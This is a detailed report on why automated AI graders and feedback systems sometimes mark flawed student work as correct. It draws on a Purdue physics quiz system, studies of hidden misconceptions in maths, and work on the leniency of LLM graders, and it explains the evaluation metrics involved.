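# When an AI grader wrongly marks student work correct: how feedback stops in a revision loop, and what can prevent it

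## Revision loops and the two kinds of grading error

Automated feedback systems comment on students' work, usually within seconds. Many now handle free writing, such as a science essay or a short explanation of what a piece of code does. Recent systems often use a large language model, a program trained on huge quantities of text to interpret passages and write replies. Large courses use automated feedback because a teacher with several hundred students cannot comment on every draft while the student is still working on it.

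Wiliam (2006), in *Formative Assessment*, credits Michael Scriven with suggesting in 1967 that evaluation can either help improve something still under way or judge the finished thing. Educators call the first kind formative and the second summative. Comments on a draft are formative, while an exam mark is summative. A university or an employer can use an exam mark to see what the student could do on the day, even if the student never looks at it again, but formative feedback helps only if the student acts on it. *Focus on Formative Feedback* (Shute, 2008) defines such feedback as information meant to change how learners think or behave so that they learn better.

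People disagree about how strictly to apply that idea. *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 15* (2026) sorts current definitions of formative assessment into nested groups. The loosest definitions require only information about the student's thinking. Stricter ones require that the information could be useful, or that someone uses it to try to improve the student's performance, and the strictest require that performance does improve. Marking a flawed essay correct is hard to count as formative assessment under any but the loosest definitions, because the student receives information but can't do anything useful with it.

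There is good recent evidence that feedback on drafts can improve student work. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) describes a randomized trial with 354 students in a large economics course. Before revising, some students got comments that teaching assistants had written unaided, and others got comments from assistants who had seen suggestions from an AI system. The AI-assisted group produced better revisions, and the gain grew as assistants adopted more of the suggestions. But the assistants could edit or discard anything the system proposed, and most of the systems relevant here have nobody who can do that.

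### How a revision loop runs

A revision loop is a cycle in which a student submits work, gets automated feedback, revises and submits again. Dey, Gnesdilow and colleagues, in *Potential Pitfalls of False Positives*, studied one with 238 American eighth-graders. The students ran experiments on a virtual roller coaster and wrote essays explaining the physics. A program called PyrEval split each essay into sentences and searched them for six key ideas about height, mass and energy. The student then saw a chart with a green check mark beside each idea the program had found, an orange question mark beside each one it had not, and an estimate of how reliable each detection was. Students were supposed to use the chart to work out what was missing, then revise and resubmit the essay.

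Other loops differ in the details, but in each one the grader classifies the student's text before the student gets a message. This classification is the verdict, which is either "correct" or some kind of error. PyrEval gives a separate verdict on each of the six ideas. Other graders give one verdict for the whole text, and some choose from a list of named error types.

### The verdict as a gate

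The grader's verdict largely determines what feedback the student receives. *AI-Enabled grading with near-domain data for scaling feedback with human-level accuracy* (2025) says automated grading comes first because once a system has categorized a response, it can easily attach a template comment. Orgill, Rice and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders*, describe a grader for mathematical proofs that works this way. A language model finds the part of the marking criteria that the proof fails to meet, and the student receives a prewritten comment for that part rather than feedback written by the model.

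So a student whose work is labelled with an error gets help aimed at that error, while a student whose work is marked "correct" gets confirmation or a general remark. Lee, Bralin and colleagues (2026) built a physics system at Purdue University that works this way. In *Towards Just-in-Time Adaptive Feedback*, they call wrongly marking work correct a "catastrophic failing mode". In *The Correct Answer Trap*, Imran and Bulathwela (2026) propose a more elaborate arrangement for school mathematics, in which an unclear explanation leads to a follow-up question and a suspected misconception leads to a further check and then a teacher. Clear reasoning still gets only confirmation. They point out that the quality of the feedback doesn't matter if the system sends a student down the wrong route.

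The gate can also end a student's work on a question. In *Strategies for Deploying Unreliable AI Graders in High-Transparency High-Stakes Exams*, Azad, Chen and colleagues gave students in an introductory programming course up to three attempts to explain a piece of code. A "correct" verdict ended the question, even if the answer was wrong.

Some designs still give students some feedback after marking an answer correct. In *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?*, Li, Hsu and colleagues studied a version of that course's homework tool that showed students model answers after every submission, whatever the verdict. A student whose wrong answer was marked correct could therefore spot the mistake by reading the model answer. Many didn't read that far, and Li and colleagues found that they learned less as a result.

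The gate is still a reasonable idea, because making every student with a sound answer rework it would waste their time and probably teach some of them to ignore the system. But it depends on accurate verdicts, and the grader can mark correct work as wrong or incorrect work as right.

### False passes and false fails

A false pass is flawed work that the grader judges correct. A false fail is sound work that the grader judges wrong.

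| | Verdict: "correct" | Verdict: an error |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound work** | Right verdict: the student gets confirmation | False fail: the student gets a correction for a mistake that isn't there |
| **Flawed work** | False pass: the student gets confirmation of a mistake | Right verdict: the student gets help with the mistake |

A grader that chooses among several error types can also correctly mark an essay as flawed but give the wrong flaw. This error may lead the student to fix the wrong thing, but it isn't a false pass, because the student still learns that the essay needs work.

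Most papers on AI grading use the statistical terms "false positive" and "false negative", whose meanings depend on what the grader is trying to detect. Li and colleagues, Dey and colleagues, and Azad and colleagues treat a correct answer or a correct idea as the thing to detect, so a false positive is a false pass. Imran and Bulathwela are looking for misconceptions, particularly hidden ones, where flawed reasoning happens to reach the right answer. For them, a false positive is a sound explanation that the system flags, which is a false fail, and a false negative is a misconception that the system misses.

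Two papers can agree that letting flawed work through is the worse mistake and still seem to contradict each other, because they use opposite names for it. Li and colleagues call it a false positive, and they advise teachers whose main goal is mastery of the material to concentrate on reducing false positives. Imran and Bulathwela call it a false negative and regard it as the more serious error. They consider false positives harmless in an automated tutor, since the only consequence is an extra question to the student.

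From here on, this report uses "false pass" for a false positive and "false fail" for a false negative, because even specialists can mix up the statistical terms. Li and colleagues write at one point that the instructors of their course had chosen to reduce false positives because students' unhappiness about false negatives was more visible. That makes sense only if they meant that the instructors had chosen to reduce false negatives, and an earlier paper on the same course confirms that the instructor had tuned the grader that way.

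### What accuracy leaves out

Developers most often report accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right. For a revision loop, the false-pass rate matters more. It is the share of flawed work that the grader marks correct, and so the chance that a student who needs help won't get it. The false-fail rate is the share of sound work that the grader marks wrong.

An invented example shows how much these numbers can differ. Suppose 1,000 students each submit an essay, 500 of the essays are flawed, and the grader has a false-pass rate of 20% and a false-fail rate of 10%. It passes 100 of the flawed essays and catches 400. It passes 450 of the sound ones and wrongly fails 50. Its accuracy is 85% (850 right verdicts out of 1,000), but 100 of the 550 essays it marks correct (18%) are flawed.

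Now give the same grader an easier assignment, on which only 100 of the 1,000 essays are flawed.

| | 500 flawed essays | 100 flawed essays |
|---|---|---|
| False passes | 100 | 20 |
| False fails | 50 | 90 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 89% |
| "Correct" verdicts that are wrong | 100 of 550 (18%) | 20 of 830 (2.4%) |
| Error verdicts that are wrong | 50 of 450 (11%) | 90 of 170 (53%) |
| Chance that a flawed essay passes | 20% | 20% |

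Accuracy has gone up and a "correct" verdict has become much more trustworthy, but only because a smaller share of the essays is flawed. The grader is no better at catching flaws, and a student with a flawed essay still has a one-in-five chance of being told it is fine. If *p* is the share of essays that are flawed, this grader's accuracy is 0.9 − 0.1*p*, which rises as *p* falls.

On the second assignment, a program that marked all 1,000 essays correct without reading them would be 90% accurate, because 900 of the essays are correct. That is one percentage point higher than the real grader's accuracy, but the program's false-pass rate would be 100%.

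Graders in actual use show the same gaps. *Attitudes Surrounding an Imperfect AI Autograder*, by Hsu, Li and colleagues, examines a version of the programming course's grader that was about 90% accurate, with a false-pass rate of 15% and a false-fail rate of 10%. Only 76% of the answers it marked correct were actually correct. These figures imply that roughly two-thirds of all the answers were wrong, a higher share than in either invented class.

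The roller-coaster essays are a worse case. Dey and colleagues checked 60 first drafts by hand, which gave 360 verdicts (six ideas in each essay), and found PyrEval right about 75% of the time. It had made 67 false passes and 24 false fails. Their counts imply a false-pass rate of about 45% and a false-fail rate of about 11%. PyrEval marked 105 ideas as missing, of which 81 really were, and it wrongly passed another 67, so 148 ideas were absent in all. The chart therefore pointed out only about 55% of the ideas that students had left out.

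### Why a false pass is silent

A false fail tends to get corrected because the student believes the answer was right, feels cheated and has a reason to object. The programming course gave such students an appeal button. In the lecture that introduced the grader, the instructor also asked students to report answers they thought were correct but the grader had rejected, so that the staff could improve it. This request was sensible, but it could collect only suspected false fails.

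Nobody has a comparable reason to report a false pass. A student who trusts the verdict doesn't know there is a mistake, and one who suspects a mistake stands to lose by reporting it. Of the 22 students Hsu and colleagues interviewed, 19 had never considered that the grader might pass wrong answers, and only one recalled it happening. Students were far more alert to the opposite error and overestimated it, guessing on average that the grader rejected 48% of correct answers when it actually rejected 10%.

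Official warnings can have the same blind spot. In the experiment by Orgill and colleagues, one group of students read a notice explaining that the grader was "occasionally wrong". It advised them to reword an answer if the grader had marked it incorrect, and gave no advice about answers it had marked correct. (The experiment was about trust in graders, so its designers had no particular reason to cover both cases.)

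Manual checks also often correct wrong rejections but not wrong passes. On the programming course's exams, staff regraded every answer that the AI grader had rejected. They also reviewed the answers it had accepted, to measure the false-pass rate, but never took points back. This is easy to defend as a marking policy, since few students would accept losing credit afterwards, but it doesn't help a student who still misunderstands the code.

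The system's own records also can't reveal a false pass, because it is recorded as a success. PyrEval stored each essay's result as a row of ones and zeros, with a one for every idea it had found, including those it had wrongly marked as correct. A teacher who searched those records for gaps in the class's understanding would miss the gaps behind these false passes. Researchers found the 67 false passes only by reading the essays themselves.

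*Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), a study of AI feedback on statistics exams, similarly distinguishes errors that students can easily notice from errors that they can't. A student who loses the mark for entering 0.30€ where the answer key has 30 cents will probably see what went wrong. The more serious error, according to the study, is feedback that explains a concept wrongly but convincingly, because it "silently" plants the wrong idea. With a false pass, the wrong idea was already the student's own, but it is just as hard for the student to notice.

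The silence also affects how people set up graders. Most graders have an adjustable threshold for accepting an answer, and changing it to reduce one kind of error usually increases the other. The programming course's instructor deliberately set it to allow more false passes, judging false fails more harmful to the course. That was a reasonable choice given what the instructor could see at the time, since there were many complaints about false fails and hardly any student knew that false passes existed.

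## How an essay label decides what the student is told

The physics system that Lee and colleagues built at Purdue University is part of a research project that the US National Science Foundation has funded since 2023. According to ECR Hub's *Research on Automated Formative Feedback of Problem-Solving Strategy Writing in Introductory Physics*, the project set out to find how accurately a program can score essays in which students describe their approach to a problem, and how much feedback on those essays helps students solve the problem. Lee and colleagues tried one version in a live course in spring 2026. In tests the program often misjudged the essays, but the class did far better on the quiz question than earlier classes had.

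### The two-block question

The course teaches mechanics to about 3,300 engineering and science students a year, who take a 40-minute online quiz each week. In the question Lee and colleagues used, one block sits on top of another. A horizontal force pushes the bottom block, and the two move together. Students find the force the top block exerts on the bottom one.

Suppose the top block has a mass of 2 kg and the bottom block 3 kg, the floor is frictionless, and the push is 10 newtons to the right. The push moves 5 kg in total, so both blocks accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. The top block needs 2 × 2 = 4 newtons to the right to keep up, and friction from the bottom block supplies it. By Newton's third law, the top block exerts an equal and opposite force on the bottom block, so the answer is 4 newtons to the left.

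Each wrong option matches a mistake that students commonly make, and Lee and colleagues named their error types after these mistakes.

| Option | Answer with these numbers | Label | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 newtons left | correct | Nothing |
| B | 4 newtons right | direction | The force points the wrong way |
| C | 6 newtons left | position | The student used the bottom block's mass |
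| D | 6 newtons right | position-direction | Both mistakes |

The options cover every combination of which block's mass to use and which way the force points. B and D are also real forces in the problem. B is the force the bottom block exerts on the top one, and D is the net force on the bottom block, so a student can calculate either correctly and still answer the wrong question.

### Essays labelled by the student's answer

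A strategy essay is a short text in which a student explains in words how they would solve a problem. At Purdue, it must be at least 50 words long and contain no numbers, symbols or formulae. The ban exists because physics students often look for a formula whose variables match the problem and plug in values without asking which principle applies. Students earn extra credit worth 10% of the quiz for writing one. In fall 2024, 1,418 students wrote 11,948 essays across 11 quizzes.

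The researchers knew which option each student had picked, and they used it to assign an error type to each past essay. If a student chose B, they labeled the essay a direction error. Labeling thousands of essays this way takes little work, but the label describes the student's answer rather than the essay. Munsell, Rebello and Rebello tried to predict right and wrong answers from essays in an earlier Purdue course, and they warned in *Using natural language processing to predict student problem solving performance* that the answer is only a proxy for the quality of the essay.

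Other studies of first-semester physics students suggest that a correct answer is a loose proxy for correct reasoning. Savage and Rebello (2025), in *Using an LLM to Investigate Students' Explanations on Conceptual Physics Questions*, quote a student who correctly said that a steel block would move faster than a wooden one after a bullet hit each. The student wrongly explained that the wooden block doesn't conserve momentum. Labelling by answer would count that essay as correct.

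The link also weakens when a question is easy. In *Students' Perceptions to a Large Language Model's Generated Feedback and Scores* (Allen, Shanker and Rebello, 2025), a language model scored essays out of 5. On a hard question, students who had picked the right option averaged 2.14 and the others averaged 1.12. On an easier question, the averages were 2.77 and 2.53, with a typical spread of about one point either side, so it was almost impossible to tell from an essay's score which option its writer had chosen.

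To deal with this problem, Lee and colleagues had experts, both faculty and instructors, write feedback by hand on 50 past essays, looking at both the essay and the student's answer. In one example, a student picked the right option but never gave the direction of the force in the essay. The expert praised the essay and added a reminder about direction. Lee and colleagues point out that a student who got the direction wrong could have written much the same essay. A reader who saw only the essay couldn't tell the two students apart, but the expert's comment would be useful to both.

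### What the model has to produce

During the quiz, a student types an essay into a box below the question, submits it and gets a message a few seconds later. The student can then revise the essay and submit it again. The model reads each new version without seeing the earlier ones.

The prompt (the text that the model receives along with the essay) contains the physics question, definitions of the four labels and a set of past essays with their labels and the experts' feedback. Lee and colleagues instruct the model to return four things:

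- a classification, which is one of the four labels
- a confidence score from 1 to 5
- a second classification, for the label that it considers next most likely
- a feedback message of about 50 words.

Three of the four fields shape the message to the student. If the classification is an error, the message should highlight that error. If it is "correct", the message "can be general" and mention some common mistakes. If the second label differs from the first, the message should take account of both. The fourth field, the confidence score, has no described use.

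The error labels have strict definitions. An essay counts as a direction error if it gives the wrong direction or none at all, and the position label also covers essays that don't say which object they are about. This is sensible for teaching, since a student who leaves out the direction may well not have thought about it, but it conflicts with labels based on the answer option the student chose. Under the prompt's definitions, the essay in the experts' example is a direction error, but it is labelled "correct" because the student chose option A. A model that followed the prompt perfectly would therefore be marked wrong on that essay when tested against the students' answers.

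This design also ties feedback to the grade less strictly than the proof grader described earlier, which attaches a prewritten comment to each failed criterion. At Purdue, one model is given the essay and the experts' examples, and it produces the label and the message in a single response. The label influences the message, but the model can still mention a missing direction in an essay it has just labelled "correct".

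### What a student reads after a wrong "correct"

Lee and colleagues call a false pass "catastrophic" because a model that wrongly labels an essay "correct" then "does not provide necessary interventions". They add that predicting the error type from an essay alone is hard even for people, because students leave out important details, sometimes through oversight and sometimes because they don't understand the concept. They suggest giving the model more information about the student, or making students follow a fixed structure that requires every necessary concept to appear.

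Their prompt makes the failure milder than the word "catastrophic" implies. A student heading for option B might write that friction drags the bottom block along in the direction of the push. With a "direction" verdict, this student should get a message about which way the force points. With a "correct" verdict, the student should instead get a general message about common mistakes, which may well include a reminder to check the direction.

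A student with a false pass gets no sign that the warning applies to them in particular. If they think their essay is fine, they can easily assume that a list of common mistakes is about other people. After the quiz, about 78% of students said the feedback had been helpful, and roughly half of the reasons they gave were that it confirmed they had understood. That confirmation is valuable to students who have understood, but a student with a false pass would probably have reported the same benefit.

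### How often the labels were right

Lee and colleagues tested several ways of predicting the label from the essay. The results below are for methods that predict a single label.

| Method | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifier | 50.0% | 28.4 |
| Language model, no examples (zero-shot) | 21.0% | 12.7 |
| Language model, three examples per label (few-shot) | 42.4% | 33.5 |

The fine-tuned classifier is a small language model trained further on about 1,100 essays from fall 2024. The other two rows are for DeepSeek-R1, a much larger open-weight model run on the university's own computers so that the essays stayed there. The version that students had also used the second label, which raised accuracy to 60.6% in the same tests.

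In these tests, a predicted label counts as right if it matches the label from the student's answer. Picking one of the four labels at random would be right 25% of the time, so the language model did slightly worse than chance until it saw some examples.

Macro F1 takes more explaining. For any one label, precision is the share of essays given that label that really belong under it, and recall is the share of essays belonging under it that the grader finds. The F1 score combines the two:

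F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A label's F1 score is low if either its precision or its recall is low. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all the labels, here on a scale from 0 to 100, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. The fine-tuned classifier has the best accuracy in the table but not the best macro F1, because its training data had so few examples of some labels that it never got them right.

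These numbers are rough. Lee and colleagues held back a tenth of the 1,100 essays to test the fine-tuned classifier. If they tested the language model on the same essays, each score is based on about 110 essays and could easily be nine points too high or too low.

Labels taken from the option a student chose may also make the model look worse at judging reasoning than it is. Savage and Rebello instead compared a language model's decisions about whether each explanation was right with a human grader's. The two agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.65 to 0.89 across three questions (kappa corrects for chance agreement, and 1 is perfect). The task was easier, with two possible verdicts instead of four, and the model was different. Still, the result suggests that some of the errors at Purdue come from asking the model to guess something that the essay doesn't reveal.

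### Why the false-pass rate is unknown

Macro F1, like accuracy, doesn't show how often the system passed flawed work. A confusion matrix would show this by counting how often essays with each true label received each verdict, but Lee and colleagues don't publish one.

The gap matters a great deal, as two invented graders show. Suppose they both label the same 100 essays, of which 40 are sound and 20 contain each of the three error types. Both graders pass 30 of the sound essays and correctly name 4 errors of each type. They differ only in what they do with the other 48 flawed essays. (Each grader also uses the three error labels equally often.)

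| | Grader 1 | Grader 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sound essays marked "correct" | 30 | 30 |
| Sound essays marked as errors | 10 | 10 |
| Flawed essays given the right error type | 12 | 12 |
| Flawed essays given the wrong error type | 38 | 8 |
| Flawed essays marked "correct" | 10 | 40 |
| Accuracy | 42% | 42% |
| Macro F1 | 33.8 | 33.6 |
| False-pass rate | 17% | 67% |

Both graders have almost exactly the same scores as the few-shot model at Purdue. With Grader 1, most students with flawed essays learn that something is wrong, although the error label is often incorrect. With Grader 2, two-thirds of them are told that their work is fine. Grader 2's extra false passes lower its F1 score for "correct", but it also assigns fewer wrong error labels, which raises its other three F1 scores by nearly the same amount.

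Publishing the F1 score for each label would help, but it wouldn't show how often the grader wrongly passes essays. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) explains that a label's F1 score doesn't depend on how the mistakes divide between false positives and false negatives. A grader that wrongly passes 30 essays and wrongly fails 10 can have the same F1 score for "correct" as one with those numbers reversed.

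Munsell and colleagues did publish a confusion matrix for their earlier classifier, which predicted only whether a student would solve a problem about a pendulum correctly. In a test on essays from spring 2021, about 80% of its predictions were right. Of the 801 students who got the problem wrong, it predicted that 106 would get it right, a false-pass rate of 13%. Of the 679 who got it right, it predicted that 190 would get it wrong, a false-fail rate of 28%. It was therefore more likely to fail a student who was right than to pass one who was wrong, which is the safer tendency in a revision loop. These rates can't be applied to the newer system, because the physics problem, the method and the set of labels were all different, and the newer results don't include the counts needed to calculate its own.

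### The result in class

Lee and colleagues compared answers to the two-block question over four consecutive semesters. More than half of the class got it wrong in the earlier semesters, but fewer than 10% did in spring 2026, when the feedback system was in place. The researchers describe this as an improvement of over 80%, which is consistent with the share of right answers rising from a little under half to a little over 90%.

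A jump of more than 40 percentage points is too large to explain by one class being stronger than the last. Something about spring 2026 very probably helped students pick the right option, but it is much less certain that the feedback accounts for all of the gain.

Students were not randomly assigned to use the system, so anything else that changed between semesters could have contributed. The question had been in use for at least three semesters, so even though the quizzes were proctored, a student could have heard about it from someone who took the course earlier. There is no evidence that this happened. Students also earned bonus credit for using the system, whatever answer they gave, so the incentives may have differed from those in earlier semesters.

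It isn't clear which students are in the comparison, either. About 1,800 students take the course each spring, and Lee and colleagues count 1,042 uses of the system. If the spring 2026 figure covers only students who used the system, it describes students willing to do optional work, while the earlier figures may describe everyone in the course.

The timing of the writing may also have differed. In the quizzes that Allen and colleagues studied, students solved the problem before describing how they did it. In spring 2026, students could write an essay and get a response before committing to an answer. Putting a strategy into words may itself improve problem solving, and Munsell and colleagues had already planned to have students write first. If the earlier classes answered the two-block question in the old order, the change of order could explain some of the gain, even if the feedback had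 no effect.

The result also comes from a single quiz question, which students answered with the help still on the screen. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they need to try the system on more topics. A later test without the system would be even more informative, because it would show whether students had learned the physics or had only got through the question.

### Explaining good answers from poor labels

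The class did well even though the labels were so unreliable, and Lee and colleagues credit the experts' feedback. They think the examples taught the model to bring up concepts that might be missing or wrong, whichever label it had chosen. The example of the essay with no direction supports this, because the student had picked the right answer and the expert still raised the direction. A model that imitated such comments would often give useful advice even when its label was wrong.

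The design of the question makes this explanation more plausible. The four options differ only in which block's mass the student uses and which way the force points, so a general message about common mistakes is likely to mention at least one of the two possible errors. A student who carefully checks both will arrive at option A, even if the model mislabeled the essay. A false pass may therefore do little damage on this question. If a question had a dozen possible misconceptions, a general reminder would be much less likely to mention the right one.

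If that is what happened, the system worked more by reminding everyone of the same two points than by diagnosing individual students. Two randomized trials give some reason to take this possibility seriously, although neither involved physics essays.

In *LLM Feedback Isn't Automatically Better*, Johnson, Dittel and colleagues compared two kinds of feedback on fill-in-the-blank questions in online textbooks. After a wrong answer, students got either a message that a language model had written about that answer or a fixed response, usually a hint. On their next action, 16.5% of the first group and 16.9% of the second gave the right answer, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The company behind the study makes both kinds of feedback. It used a small, cheap model for the tailored messages, so a stronger model might have done better.

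*How Adding Metacognitive Requirements in Support of AI Feedback in Practice Exams* (Ahmad, Karger and Ravi, 2025) reports a trial with 1,002 students in a biology course. Some students got AI-written feedback on their practice exams, some got links to the textbook, and the rest learned only whether each answer was right. The researchers found no significant difference in performance between the groups. They think that having to explain every answer and rate their confidence helped students more than the feedback did. That could well be true, but all three groups had to do both, so the evidence comes from surveys and interviews, not from the random assignment.

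The Purdue data can't separate these possibilities. Earlier classes wrote strategy essays without this feedback, but other things may have changed between semesters. To isolate the effect of tailored feedback, Lee and colleagues would have needed to divide the spring 2026 class at random into three groups: one that got the system's messages, one that got the same two reminders whatever they wrote, and one that wrote an essay before answering but got no feedback. They also report no human marking of the essays from the live quiz, which would be needed to compare the answers of students whose flawed essays the model passed with those of students whose flaws it caught.

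Fewer than 10% of students in the class finished with a wrong answer, so false passes can't have led more than that share to one. But false passes could have left more students than that with faulty reasoning. A student could have held on to a mistaken idea about friction, read a general reminder to check the direction, switched from B to A and been counted as a success.

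## Why automated graders and tutors accept flawed reasoning

A grader can pass flawed work because the text contains too little evidence, or because the grader relies on the wrong part of the evidence it has. Stronger models help a lot with the second problem but very little with the first. Leniency also depends on how people set up the grader, and a prompt that works well on one exam can fail badly on another.

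### A right answer hides flawed reasoning

Many systems receive a student's answer along with the explanation, and a right answer usually means that the reasoning was sound. Imran and Bulathwela (2026), in *Catching The Correct Answer Trap*, studied the exceptions, known as hidden misconceptions, in which a right answer comes with flawed reasoning. They used 20,964 responses from Eedi, a mathematics platform. In each response, a student had answered one of 15 multiple-choice questions and briefly explained the choice. Expert raters had judged every response. About 60% had a right answer and sound reasoning, and 38% had a wrong answer that revealed a misconception. Only 343, or 1.6%, had a right answer and flawed reasoning.

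Two questions produced 71% of those 343 cases. One asked for (−8) − (−5). Subtracting −5 is the same as adding 5, so the answer is −8 + 5 = −3. A student who doesn't know this might ignore the signs, subtract the smaller number from the larger (8 − 5 = 3), and then put a minus sign in front because both numbers are negative, which also gives −3. On (−5) − (−8), the same rule gives −3, but the right answer is −5 + 8 = 3. On the first question, a grader can tell students who understand negative numbers from students who follow this rule only if it reads the explanation well.

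The other question asked for A in A/10 = 9/15. The answer is 6, which a student can reach by computing 9 − 3 without understanding proportion. The equation 2y = 24 has no similar flawed route to the right answer, and it produced almost no hidden misconceptions.

The two risky questions were risky because a common mistake happened to give the right answer for their particular numbers. A question writer can check for this in advance and change the numbers. Students could also solve both questions with a memorized rule, but that alone didn't make them risky. Among the other 13 questions, the ones students could solve by rote had no more hidden misconceptions than the rest.

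Imran and Bulathwela then tested how many hidden misconceptions five models could catch, using 61 that they had kept out of the training data. Two of the models were small language models that they had trained further on Eedi responses, and the other three were general-purpose models working from a prompt.

| Model | Hidden misconceptions caught (95% interval) | Sound explanations accepted |
|---|---|---|
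| T5-small, trained on Eedi | 57% (45–69%) | 95% |
| BERT-base, trained on Eedi | 54% (42–66%) | Over 99% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84% (72–91%) | 94% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82% (70–90%) | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84% (72–91%) | 55% |

With only 61 cases, the intervals are wide, but the gap between T5-small and Gemini 3 Flash is too large to attribute to chance. A detection rate also needs to be read alongside the share of sound explanations a model rejects. Llama-3.1-8B, in the last row, caught as many hidden misconceptions as Gemini but also rejected 45% of the sound explanations, so much of its success came from rejecting explanations in general.

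The small models' training data could explain their mistakes. About 97% of the right answers in the Eedi data came with sound reasoning, so a model could do very well by assuming that every right answer did. Imran and Bulathwela looked for this shortcut with integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each part of the input contributed to a model's output. The answer counted 1.19 times as much as the explanation when a model missed a hidden misconception, and 0.68 times as much when it caught one. The shortcut would produce this pattern, but such estimates can't prove what caused a verdict, and Imran and Bulathwela call their analysis exploratory.

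The shortcut barely shows in overall results. In their follow-up paper, Imran and Bulathwela ran a BERT classifier on 3,702 responses, of which 1,481 were flawed. The classifier caught every wrong answer but passed 26 of the 61 responses (43%) in which a right answer hid a misconception. Those 26 were under 2% of all flawed responses, so the overall false-pass rate was low.

Gemini caught 84% of the cases when the prompt warned it about right answers with flawed reasoning. With a prompt based on earlier research, it caught only 59%, about as many as the small models did. Letting Gemini reason for longer made its overall performance slightly worse.

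The problem extends beyond school arithmetic. Imran and Bulathwela also gave Gemini 3 Flash solutions to competition problems from PRM800K, a dataset in which people have marked reasoning errors. The model caught the error in 93.5% of the solutions with a wrong final answer, but only 83% of those with a right one. Language models wrote those solutions, and students may make different mistakes. But *Large Scale AI Grading of Handwritten Physics Assessments* (2026) reports the same tendency in physics exams, where a correct-looking final answer sometimes earned too much credit despite serious errors in the reasoning.

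The Purdue grader can't take this shortcut in the same way, because it receives the essay but not the option the student chose. Its main difficulty is what students leave out.

### Short explanations leave things out

The Purdue essay described earlier, which omits direction, has a second problem that is easy to miss. It gives the top block's acceleration as the block's mass times the net force on both blocks, divided by their total mass. With the numbers used earlier, that is 2 × 10 ÷ 5 = 4, which is the friction force in newtons. The actual acceleration is 2 metres per second squared. The student either wrote "acceleration" but meant "force", or confused the two.

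The expert let this pass. That may well have been right, since this student chose the correct option, but a grader that sees only the essay has no such reason to be charitable. (Lee and colleagues paraphrased the essays they published, so the slip may not even be the student's.)

Omissions limit how accurate any grader can be. Suppose 100 students write essentially the same essay. They name friction and use the right mass but never mention direction. Sixty of them have the right direction in mind and 40 don't. A grader that sees only the essays, however capable, has to treat them all alike. It makes 40 false passes if it passes them and 60 false fails if it fails them.

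Real essays differ more than that, but very short explanations differ almost as little. The Eedi explanations average 16 words, and Imran and Bulathwela consider many of them ambiguous. One of their models marked a few of the hidden misconceptions as unclear, and in most of those cases the human raters couldn't name a specific misconception either.

Every grader therefore needs a default for handling what an answer leaves unsaid, and experts don't agree on one. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar exam answer that relied on a good-faith exception without citing the section of law that contains it. One examiner gave the answer 1 mark, while two others gave it 7 and 8. The marking rules allow either reading. Three AI judges, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all gave it 5.5 or 6 because they credited the point as implied. Their close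 agreement shows only that they handled the omission in the same way, not that their marks were right.

### Feedback that checks for content

Some graders check for the right content without testing whether the student understands it. PyrEval, the program that marked the roller-coaster essays, was designed to work this way. A language model should do better because it can follow a whole argument.

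Zhao, Jiao and Xu (2026), in *Beyond Score Accuracy*, give some reason to doubt that it always does. They analysed 3,041 answers by computer science students at a Spanish university to 50 open questions. Each answer came with an instructor's mark out of 10 and written comment, plus a mark and comment from each of three language models, which had the instructor's ideal answer for comparison.

| Share of comments that… | Instructor, all answers | Models, all answers | Instructor, answers with 0–2 marks | Models, answers with 0–2 marks |
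|---|---|---|---|---|
| flag a misconception | 15% | 5–7% | 31.5% | 5–7% |
| praise something | 64% | 78–87% | 23% | 47–57% |
| suggest an improvement | 16% | 75–92% | 3% | 60–77% |

The instructor flagged misconceptions twice as often on the weakest answers as on answers overall, while the models flagged them at nearly the same rate on both. But 60 to 89% of the models' comments pointed out missing content, compared with 78% of the instructor's. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models' feedback works mainly as a checklist of what the student covered.

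Suppose a student writes that in test-driven development, programmers write the code first and the tests afterwards, which is backwards. A comment that praises the student for mentioning tests and suggests adding more detail could be entirely accurate and still not correct the mistake.

The models' marks followed the instructor's fairly closely, with correlations of 0.79 to 0.82, so a student with a very weak answer would usually have got a low mark along with these comments, not a false pass. But a student who is about to revise needs to know what is wrong, and a list of things to add doesn't identify mistaken ideas already on the page.

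The method probably accounts for some of the difference. Zhao and colleagues sorted the comments by keyword, using words such as "incorrect" or forms of "confuse" to identify those that addressed a misconception. They checked a sample by hand, but the search would miss a tactful correction that avoided those words. The instructor's comments also averaged 59 words, against 23 to 28 for the models, which left more room to discuss a misconception. All three models (DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen-flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) were low-cost.

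Asking for a separate score for reasoning didn't solve the problem. Each model gave one score for how well an answer covered the key concepts and another for how well the student justified it. The two scores rose and fell almost together, so the second added little information. The instructor gave only one mark per answer, so it is unknown whether a person's separate scores would have differed more.

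A much stronger model does better but still makes this kind of mistake. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, AlGhamdi (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 mark handwritten exams from a computer graphics course in Saudi Arabia. The model's totals on 20 papers had a correlation of 0.97 with those of AlGhamdi, who teaches the course. Where students had lost marks, about 93% of the model's comments were accurate. But one of its three recurring errors was giving credit for keywords without the understanding behind them. AlGhamdi also describes an earlier study in which the most common failure of the much older ChatGPT 3.5 was a related one, accepting answers to a similar but different question.

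### The same grader can be lenient or strict

The three models in the Spanish data differed considerably in how strictly they marked the same answers. Out of 10 marks, Qwen-flash averaged 1.28 above the instructor and DeepSeek 0.55 below, while Gemini's average was almost the same as the instructor's. A single model could also be too strict on one topic and too lenient on another. Zhao and colleagues report that DeepSeek was 1.16 marks too strict on software architecture but 0.32 too lenient on Spring Boot, a framework for building web services.

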